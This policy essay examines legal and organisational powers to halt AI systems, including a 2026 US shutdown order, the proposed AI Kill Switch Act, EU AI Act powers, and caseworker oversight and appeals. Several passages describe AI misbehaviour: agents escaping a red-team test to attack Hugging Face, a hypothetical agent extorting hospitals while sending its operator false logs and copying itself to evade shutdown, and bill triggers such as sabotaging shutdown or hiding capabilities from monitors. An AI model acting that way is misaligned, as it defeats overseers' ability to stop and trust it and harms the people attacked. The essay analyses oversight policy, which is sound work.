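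By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests from people writing or repairing ordinary code. The classifier was the only measure that addressed the flaw behind the order. Anthropic also accepted security commitments in exchange for Commerce dropping the licence requirement, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

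Some of these promises continue earlier work, and Anthropic presents others as its own proposals. They may well be good policy. But the exchange created a risk that the government could extract concessions unrelated to the original danger, because a vendor losing business every day cannot easily refuse. If Lutnick had named the repair as the condition for release when he issued the order, Anthropic could have made the repair and demanded the release.

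The June order probably also made companies take the government's non-binding requests more seriously. HSF Kramer notes that later that month the administration reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. An executive order of 2 June had set up a pre-release review of new models, which it described as voluntary. But a company may not feel free to decline just after the government has switched off a competitor's product. If it complies with a request, there is no decision for anyone to challenge in court.

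### What the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement, so one official would hold the power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

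The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, a system can drop below this threshold without becoming any less dangerous. For example, a model whose computing would cost $150 million today would no longer be covered once prices fell by more than a third. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this.

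The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. That phrase could mean each system separately or all of a company's large systems together. Under the first reading, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June 2026, because the model did not exist in 2025 and earned nothing that year. Under the second, the bill would cover a new model from its first day. The difference matters because people know least about a model in its first months.

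Each company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability, or moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version would help the county most, because caseworkers could keep setting hours. But the Secretary could decide not to require any of the gentler measures.

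The Secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

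The last kind requires no minimum amount of harm, so a coding agent that changed its own permissions to finish a task faster might qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that any action taken in response must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

In other ways the list is narrow. The incident must already have happened, so a test showing that a model was about to do harm would not allow the Secretary to stop it. A jailbreak like Amazon's would probably not qualify, since a person who tricks a model into finding software flaws has not caused any of the four listed incidents. The bill would therefore not have authorised the June order, but it would not have prevented it either, because it leaves the export-control laws unchanged.

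The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Even then, the unreleased model might not qualify, because the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. An amendment covering any system that reaches computers outside its developer's control would solve both problems.

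### What happens after an order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would verify compliance by inspection or other means and report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that report. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might struggle to judge whether an order was justified.

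The company would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The petition would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not respond in time, the petition would count as refused. This rule would prevent the Secretary from delaying the case indefinitely, but it would also allow a refusal without explanation.

The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, and the text does not require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. Federal appeals courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they consider a case. But in April the D.C. Circuit declined to do so when Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk, which suggests a company can't count on quick relief.

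Only the company that receives the order has these rights. If the Secretary shut down the county's model because of an incident at a power station, the county would receive a notice if practicable, but it could not petition the Secretary or use the bill's route to the D.C. Circuit, and neither could a company in Legion's position. Vendors and their customers often want different things from an appeal. A vendor may accept a long shutdown to stay on good terms with the government, while a customer may need only one harmless use restored. The bill could let customers ask for an exception for such a use without reopening the whole order.

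The bill sets no expiry date for a shutdown order and no conditions for lifting it, so a company that has lost its appeal must wait until the Secretary chooses to let the model return, even if it has fixed the fault.

A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, and fines for other violations could reach $2 million a day. The Secretary would have to give the company a hearing before fining it. The smallest company covered earns $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million fine would be almost fifteen times that daily revenue. A company earning $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, could afford to resist for some time. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the law.

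One clause weakens the whole scheme by excusing any violation caused by a technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed when the Secretary ordered a shutdown might therefore owe no penalty if it repaired the switch in that time. This rule is reasonable for a late report but strange for an emergency stop. Requiring companies to test their switches regularly would expose defects before the switches were needed.

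On 30 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, which will help him reintroduce the bill if it fails.

### Rival proposals and the European Commission's powers

Other members of Congress are also working on AI bills. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy, a Republican, was about to propose another kill switch and that the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of its AI bills. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would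 bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would let states keep stricter rules, but she had not published the text by the end of November. If Congress overrides state laws and then gives the federal government only weak powers, state and local governments will not be able to add stronger ones.

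Rasser, an executive at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposes a new agency with fixed leadership terms, protected funding and a duty to publish its findings. The agency would match the remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and closer monitoring. A moderate increase in the risk of misuse would call for narrower access and more detailed records. If people could get past the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, the agency could restrict access until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Only an acute threat to national security would justify an emergency order. The agency would then spend up to 72 hours checking the evidence, impose a temporary remedy, and give a written decision within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

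These limits might not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted eighteen days, because Rasser's timetable allows a temporary order to last for weeks. But they might have prevented it, because Amazon's jailbreak appears to belong on the lowest step. The greater weakness of his plan is the 72-hour review, which is fast for an investigation but slow if an agent is already attacking hospitals. Someone else would have to stop the agent during those three days. The government would also need enough staff to carry out the plan. By Rasser's count, its present testing centre has about 30 people and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024.

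Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a similar power a few days before Lutnick's letter arrived. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic objected to the June order on much the same grounds. Vendors have an interest in a slow and predictable process, but so do their customers.

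European Union law already includes a power to shut down an AI model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, equal to thirty days of the highest American daily fine.

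Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the same article lets it order the model's withdrawal, a far more drastic step, if that is merely "necessary and appropriate". European courts also expect public measures to be proportionate, which should discourage the Commission from choosing withdrawal first. The Commission can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requiring anything, and can make the provider's promises binding. This process suits a danger that develops over months better than an attack in progress.

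| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | Rasser's proposal | European Union's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials | A new independent agency | European Commission |
| Trigger | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence; no technical details given | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | For an emergency order, a credible and acute threat | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" |
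| Scope | All foreigners' access to two models; in practice, everyone's | From one account to a whole system | Four steps, from a repair to an emergency order | From reducing a risk to recalling the model |
| Time limit | None; lasted eighteen days | None | Written decision within 30 days, or the order lapses | None for a withdrawal |
| Review | Very limited in court | The same Secretary; D.C. Circuit; vendor only | Independent validation, then the courts | European Union courts |
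| Status | Lifted on 30 June | In a House committee on 30 November | Not in law | In force |

Only Rasser's proposal, among the four, would require whoever holds the shutdown power to justify a continuing shutdown by a fixed date. The Kill Switch Act could adopt that rule, or the short renewable orders in Perez's plan, without creating a new agency.

### Why a lawful order may not stop a model quickly

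The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled access to both models and obeyed. If a vendor cannot or will not stop a model, officials may consider cutting off the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

The proposed responses escalate in steps. Developers and deployers first try to detect the problem, then disconnect the model from networks and cancel its passwords. The developer can shut down the model, or the data centre's operator can shut down the data centre. After that, officials can try to force network companies to cut the connections and, as a last resort, have the site disconnected from the power grid. Every step can fail, for example because the model has passwords that nobody knows about or because copies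 of it are running on computers that the developer does not control.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A medium-sized firm licenses a vendor's model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments it calls consulting fees. It sends the firm false activity records, so the firm notices nothing wrong. The vendor has no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

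The Secretary would have the authority to order a shutdown under the Kill Switch Act, but the order would be of little use here because there would be nobody suitable to receive it. The firm probably earns far less than $500 million from the technology, so the Act would not bind it. The Act would not bind the data centre or the electricity company either, because neither sells an AI system. It might bind the vendor, but the vendor could not reach the agent.

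Cutting the power would face legal and physical obstacles. The rules for the electricity grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). Officials could eventually obtain a court order, but the agent might copy itself elsewhere while they waited. They would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so an agent could be in many more places. Disconnecting the building might not be enough, because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

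The study deals with a moderately dangerous agent whose location can be identified. In a national catastrophe, officials might well ignore the legal obstacles, and even perfect laws would not stop an agent that could move to new machines faster than anyone could issue an order. Between those extremes, preparation could save a lot of time. Congress could settle in advance which court hears an urgent request, what evidence it needs, and who at the data centre must switch off the backup power supply.

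Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision. This is a little unfair to the Kill Switch Act, which would require vendors to maintain working switches and let the government inspect them. Read literally, the Act might even require a vendor to keep a switch for copies that run on its customers' own machines, which would help in the invented case. But the Act makes no exception for the armed forces, so vendors might have to keep the power to switch off military copies of their models, a power the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. The president's June memorandum requires vendors to get the government's approval before disabling a system that troops depend on. Congress would have to decide whether maintaining a switch matters more than protecting military systems from a vendor's shutdown, or let vendors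 keep the switch and give the armed forces a say in its use.

Companies are trying to remove people from shutdown decisions in the fastest incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which one AI system monitors others, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such a procedure could shut down a model before an official had read the first report. However, OpenAI would define what counts as severe, and a false alarm could stop customers' work.

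## Stopping an AI system from inside the organisation that uses it

Automatic shutdowns and government orders will rarely catch an ordinary mistake in somebody's care hours. The agency's own staff are better placed to catch it, but a caseworker who spots one bad recommendation usually can't suspend the model that produced it.

### From one caseworker's doubt to a suspension

Suppose a caseworker opens the file of a man who gets 35 hours of care a week. The model recommends 21. The nurse has noted that he has to be turned in bed twice a night, yet the recommendation includes almost no night-time care.

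To notice this, the caseworker needs the notes, the old hours and the reasons for the new number in front of her when she decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing overseers the system's confidence, the main factors behind its output and its limits at that moment, and training them on cases known to be wrong. Training matters because people explain away warnings that look familiar, and a caseworker who sees odd numbers every day may stop questioning them. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment. Perez recounts that the operators blamed a common, long-standing fault. The cause was actually a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

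If a caseworker can approve a cut proposed by the AI system in five minutes but needs forty to reject it and write up her reasons, she will approve more cuts than she should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. The county could require a written reason for approving a large cut as well as for rejecting one. It would also have to stop judging caseworkers by how many files they close.

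A caseworker's override protects only the person whose case it is. If ten caseworkers each reject four cuts because night-time care was left out, the agency has forty signs of the same fault, but each caseworker knows of only four. Whoever collects and counts the reasons for overrides should not work for the manager who needs the savings.

Caseworkers most need protection from reprisal when they report that the whole scheme is faulty, because such a report embarrasses the agency far more than rejecting one number does. American safety law offers them little help. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a worker's right to refuse a task that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. Some other law, or the county's own rules, would have to protect a caseworker who fears for a resident rather than for himself.

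Finally, someone has to suspend the model, and the head of AI governance at Adobe argues in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* that most large companies can't name the person allowed to do it. The claim is based on experience rather than a survey. Adobe gives every AI system a named owner. It also has a steering committee that reports to the trust and security organisation, so whoever refuses a product does not answer to the people who gain from releasing it.

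The county's director and board would not be independent in this way, so an ombudsman or the county's lawyer might be a better choice. Whoever holds the power would need the number of reports, an estimate of how long nurses would take to do the work by hand, and a deputy to cover holidays. The thirty-day delay leaves time to check a sample of files first, if the reports arrive in the first week or two.

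### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act covers parts of this process for high-risk systems, which include tools that public authorities use to grant or reduce benefits. Article 14 concerns design, so it mainly binds the company that develops the system (the "provider"). According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a recommendation.

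Article 14 also requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". On a factory robot, the safe state is usually obvious. In the county, it would have to mean that residents keep their old hours and letters waiting in the queue do not go out. A provider would need to learn how the agency works to build that.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the system seems to present a risk when used as instructed, they must suspend it and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

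Because of the words "as instructed", the duty to suspend might not apply if the wrong cuts came from a ceiling on night-time care that the agency had added against the provider's instructions. The residents would lose the same hours, though the agency would be breaking its separate duty to follow the instructions.

Perez points out that neither article specifies who may order a halt, on what evidence, or what happens if a halt comes too late. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An agency could therefore let caseworkers override decisions in individual cases but allow only the director to suspend the system.

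The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, so either can block the action by declining to confirm. The rule has exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can cause some of the worst harm.

### Which duties apply now

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed most duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex.

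| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting staff's understanding of AI | February 2025; current wording since July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for listed uses such as benefits, credit and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| The same articles, for public authorities' systems already in use when the rules start | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

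A European agency that installed the county's model today could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply. These duties do not apply to a private company's older system unless its design changes significantly. The duty that already applies is weak, because employers must support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblowing rules have protected people who report violations of the AI Act, although some countries may be late in applying the rules, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the duty to suspend a harmful model has not started, so a caseworker who reports that her agency failed to suspend one may find that she has reported no violation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the EU's new reporting tool as a channel for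 people who work with AI providers, so it is not meant for a caseworker like her.

### Whether people use the power to override

The best recent evidence is encouraging. It comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in a US county's child protection agency. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of the 4,681 cases, they could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. They were free to ignore it.

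Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, though the workers investigated no more families overall. The workers used their own judgment as well as the score, and notes from their discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to things it did not measure, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the score did better than the score would have done alone, but could not test this directly because the law required a human decision. The trial shows that people can use a good tool well, but it did not test whether they would notice if the tool was bad.

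*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with and without help from simulated AI. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one racial group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90 percent of cases. Even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor remained vulnerable to them.

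Professionals do not necessarily catch biased AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with fair or biased AI recommendations. The professionals often rejected the advice, but no more often when it was biased, following it 55 percent of the time in both cases.

A high override rate can therefore be misleading. Suppose 50 of the county's 400 cuts are wrong and caseworkers reject 80 of the 400, an override rate of 20 percent. If they choose no better than chance, they will catch about 10 of the wrong cuts and let about 40 through. They could also do worse than chance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

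Some studies find much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing a recommendation. They switched from their first answer to follow wrong advice less than 10 percent of the time. Committing to an answer first may have helped them resist, but the experiment did not isolate that effect.

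The type of participant also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. All four that found no automation bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Experts can also give AI advice too little weight, as radiologists did on average in research described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Those radiologists still became less accurate when they saw advice that the AI was uncertain about.

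The county's caseworkers know the work and can compare the model's number with a nurse's notes, which should help. The child protection teams had two further advantages. They discussed each case together, and their tool did not propose an answer. The county could copy both by having caseworkers write down their own number before seeing the model's and discuss large cuts in pairs.

Almost all of this research concerns single recommendations. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. Such work reveals little about whether an official who can suspend a whole system will do so. Perez's incident data offer a rough indication. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, a way to stop it was available. The catalogue's bias towards failures probably inflates that share.

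### Blame without control

Ben Green, who studies government technology at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Many let a government use a risky algorithm on the condition that a person can override it. Green argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, so the policies can do harm by making a faulty tool look acceptable without making it safe.

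The promise also lets the agency shift blame to the caseworker. If the man in the example develops severe bedsores on 21 hours of care, the agency can say that she approved the cut, even though she did not choose the model, write the ceiling on night-time care or set her own caseload. Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang called a person in this position a "liability sponge", because she soaks up responsibility for a system she does not control.

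The child protection trial is good evidence against the claim that human oversight cannot work, but a weaker argument against Green's recommendation that agencies should have to show that their particular form of oversight works before they rely on it. This is because Grimon and Mills produced that evidence for one agency and one tool, and few agencies have anything comparable.

The county could test its own oversight cheaply by mixing 40 deliberately wrong recommendations into the caseworkers' files. It would withdraw any that they approved before sending a letter. If caseworkers caught 16 of the 40, the county could expect them to miss about 60% of real mistakes. It would then have no good reason to treat their signatures as a safeguard, or to punish a caseworker for missing a mistake that most of her colleagues also missed.

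### Stop-work authority

Hazardous industries have tried to give front-line workers real power to stop work. A 2013 US rule for offshore oil and gas requires operators to let everyone on site stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately, and the person in charge of the work makes sure that it stops safely. Work resumes only when the person with ultimate authority on the site decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing.

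There is little evidence that stop-work rules are effective. Companies that adopt them tend to change training and supervision at the same time, which makes controlled comparisons hard. In the best-known failure, BP and Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon rig, had told workers that anyone could stop an unsafe job, but nobody stopped the work that led to the 2010 blowout. According to the presidential commission that investigated the disaster, a survey of the crew a few weeks earlier had found that 46 percent thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

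How managers respond seems to matter more than the formal right to stop work. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. The line stops only if they have not solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of its section. Press reports in 2007 said that workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week in Toyota's Kentucky plant and twice a week in a Ford truck plant, and attributed the difference to mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Toyota's cord is mainly for quality, so the comparison is weak evidence about accidents. It does suggest that counting stops is a useful check, because if almost nobody pulls the cord, workers are more likely to be afraid of pulling it than to be building cars without faults.

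The county could adopt Toyota's arrangement almost unchanged. A caseworker would flag a cut, and a supervisor would have two working days to resolve the question with her. If they had not settled it by then, the letter would be held and the cut would stop automatically.

Other parts of stop-work authority would suit caseworkers poorly. A worker on a rig has a strong reason to act because he can often see the danger and may be its first victim. The caseworker has less reason to act because her mistake hurts someone else, weeks later, in a home she may never visit. "Imminent danger" is also too strict a test for cuts to care hours, which can do harm slowly as relatives exhaust themselves providing the missing care. And a caseworker sees too few files to justify stopping all 400 cuts, so her authority should be limited to pausing single files and formally requesting a wider review.

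### Data monitoring committees

Clinical trials use a different arrangement for harms that no individual can see. A data monitoring committee, usually a small group of doctors and a statistician, examines the results while the trial is still running. The trial's sponsor and doctors normally do not see which treatment is working better. Committee members should have no financial interest in the result, although the sponsor often pays their fees. They recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides.

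One such committee helped end a dangerous practice. In the 1980s, doctors gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and so seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared them with a placebo. In April 1989, its monitoring board recommended stopping both drugs, after 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the placebo. A doctor treating a few dozen patients could not have noticed this, because doctors expected some patients with damaged hearts to die.

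Looking at results repeatedly creates a statistical problem, because every look is another chance for luck to resemble harm. If a committee looks five times and stops whenever the difference passes the usual 5 percent test, a treatment no different from the placebo has about a 14 percent chance of being stopped. Committees therefore agree on a stopping boundary beforehand. They calculate a number called *z*, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical size of a chance difference, and recommend stopping when *z* crosses the boundary. For two groups of *n* people with event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and an average rate *p*,

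*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A single test at the 5 percent level uses a boundary of 1.96. For five looks, Stuart Pocock's method (1977) uses 2.41 at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's method (1979) uses 2.04 × √(5/*k*) at look *k*, so its boundary starts much higher and falls with each look. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

The county would need a comparison group to use such a boundary. Suppose it randomly assigns 100 assessments a month to caseworkers using the model and another 100 to nurses working without it, which would require about two full-time nurses. If 12 percent of the people assessed in the first group and 6 percent in the second soon end up in hospital, the results would develop as follows.

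| Months of data | Admissions, model / nurses | *z* | Pocock boundary | O'Brien–Fleming boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 / 6 | 1.48 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 24 / 12 | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 36 / 18 | 2.57 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 48 / 24 | 2.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |

Pocock's boundary would stop the model after three months, and O'Brien and Fleming's after four. The extra month would mean about six more admissions. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is stricter early on, which makes sense when a hasty stop could end work on a promising drug. In the county, a false halt mostly takes up nurses' time and delays savings, while a missed halt puts people in hospital, so a lower boundary for harm would be better, even if it caused more false alarms.

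The evidence for these committees consists largely of cases like the heart drugs and of the mathematics, which reliably limits false alarms when the committee follows its plan. Researchers have not randomly assigned trials to have a committee or not. Stopping a trial early for benefit is also known to exaggerate the benefit. Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 similar trials that were not. On average, the relative risk in the trials stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others, so where complete trials found a 20 percent reduction in risk, the shortened ones would report about 43 percent. Stopping because of harm is likely to exaggerate the harm too, so if a county suspends its model after a bad quarter, the true harm is probably somewhat smaller than the figures that prompted the halt.

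A committee would be weaker in the county than in a drug trial. A drug company needs to learn whether its product works, because regulators can refuse to approve it. The cuts save the agency money even if residents suffer, so the agency has more reason to ignore the committee's advice. The committee would need the power to suspend the model for a limited period, or at least to publish any recommendation that the director rejects. Random assignment is also harder to defend when one group may lose care it already has. Grimon and Mills randomised only whether workers could see a score.

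A committee also judges a model by its average results. It could correctly find that the model does no more harm on average than the nurses do, even though the woman whose care fell from 40 hours to 26 still doesn't have enough care to manage.

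## Suspending a decision at the request of the person it affects

Whatever the model's average results, the woman needs someone to check her case before the cut is made. An objection or appeal has suspensive effect if it stops a decision from taking effect until a reviewer has ruled.

Suppose she appeals ten days after the county's letter and the review takes sixty days. If her appeal has suspensive effect, she keeps her 40 hours until day 70. If it doesn't, the cut begins on day 30, and she has missed about 80 hours of help by the time she wins. The agency can't provide that help retroactively, as it could repay a cheque it wrongly stopped.

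Suspensive effect gives her a narrow right to pause. Her request suspends one decision until the reviewer rules on it. She doesn't have to prove anything first and the director can't refuse her, so the director has less unchecked power over her. The default varies by country. In Germany, an objection to an official decision generally suspends it, with exceptions such as taxes. In the Netherlands, the decision generally stays in effect unless a court orders otherwise.

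### Goldberg v. Kelly

In the late 1960s, New York City could end a family's welfare payments if a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that the family no longer qualified. The family had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at once, and the family could get an in-person hearing only afterwards. State rules required a decision within 22 working days of a request for a hearing, but officials admitted that they did not meet this deadline.

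*The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a law-review comment, describes a mother who lost her payments because her landlady wrongly reported that the mother's husband visited every night. She waited four months for a hearing. By then her landlord had evicted her and her four small children, and the children had lost weight and fallen ill, harm that back payments would not have undone.

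She joined the lawsuit that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before it stopped the payments. The city had to give recipients its reasons in advance and let them appear in person, question witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official deciding the case had to be someone who had not taken part in the original decision. The hearing did not have to be a full trial, and a state that kept paying until its ordinary hearing would not need a second one.

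The court's main reason was that stopping someone's welfare by mistake may take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone who has to spend each day looking for food is less able to challenge an agency, so cutting off the money first also makes the later review less reliable.

The city argued that most people do not challenge a cut-off, so stopping payments before a hearing saves money and reduces the number of hearings. The court agreed that if payments continued until a hearing, the city would pay some people who did not qualify and would probably never get the money back. But it said the city could reduce the loss by holding hearings sooner.

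Justice Hugo Black, who dissented, objected that the government would have to keep paying even people it believed were committing fraud. He also predicted that agencies would become slower to accept new applicants, since removing them later would be harder. The second objection is more serious, because suspensive effect preserves what someone already has and doesn't help an applicant whom the agency has just refused. If the county becomes slower to grant hours because it can't easily reduce them, people leaving hospital will wait longer for help as a result of the protection given to existing residents.

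### Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later the court limited the right. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for anxiety and back trouble. In 1972 a state agency wrote to his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, decided that he had recovered, and gave him a chance to reply in writing. His benefits then stopped without a hearing. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), which reprints the decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, sets out the three factors that American courts still use to decide what procedure a person is owed:

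1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost on all three. Disability benefits did not depend on being poor, so the court thought a recipient who lost them would probably suffer less than a family on welfare. Doctors' reports usually settled these cases, so a chance to speak in person would add little. Continuing to pay everyone who asked for a hearing would be expensive, and the money might "come out of the pockets of the deserving", because welfare budgets are limited.

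The first of these conclusions looks weak on the court's own evidence. A disabled worker whose benefits were wrongly terminated waited more than a year for a hearing and decision. In 1965, the median family of a disabled worker had $940 in liquid assets. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that Eldridge's family had already lost their home and furniture.

The woman in the county has a better case than Eldridge did under the same three factors. She depends on the care to live at home, and the dispute is about what she can do in her own bedroom, which a nurse observed once and X-rays can't show.

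Congress later gave disability recipients most of what Eldridge had asked for. In the early 1980s the government ended disability benefits for hundreds of thousands of people, and many won them back on appeal. The Social Security Administration's *§ 404.1597a. Continued benefits pending appeal of a medical cessation determination* lets people whom the government finds to have recovered keep their payments until a judge in the agency rules. This option has been available since January 1983, but people must ask for it within ten days of receiving the notice or show a good reason for being late.

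Medicaid, the public health programme that pays for much American home care, has a similar rule. If it paid for the county's care, the woman could usually keep her 40 hours by asking for a hearing before the cut began. The county could still cut them if the hearing officer found that the only dispute was about law or policy. She would therefore be more likely to keep her hours if she argued that the nurse overlooked her needs at night than if she argued only that the county had no right to use the model.

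### What European data protection law halts

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people three rights that resemble suspensive effect, but none is a general right to have a decision suspended.

| Article | When a person can use it | What has to stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18, restriction | She disputes the accuracy of data or has objected under Article 21; also if the processing is unlawful or she needs the data for a legal claim | Most uses of the data apart from storing it; in a dispute or objection, until the organisation has checked | Uses she agrees to, or that serve legal claims, other people's rights or an important public interest |
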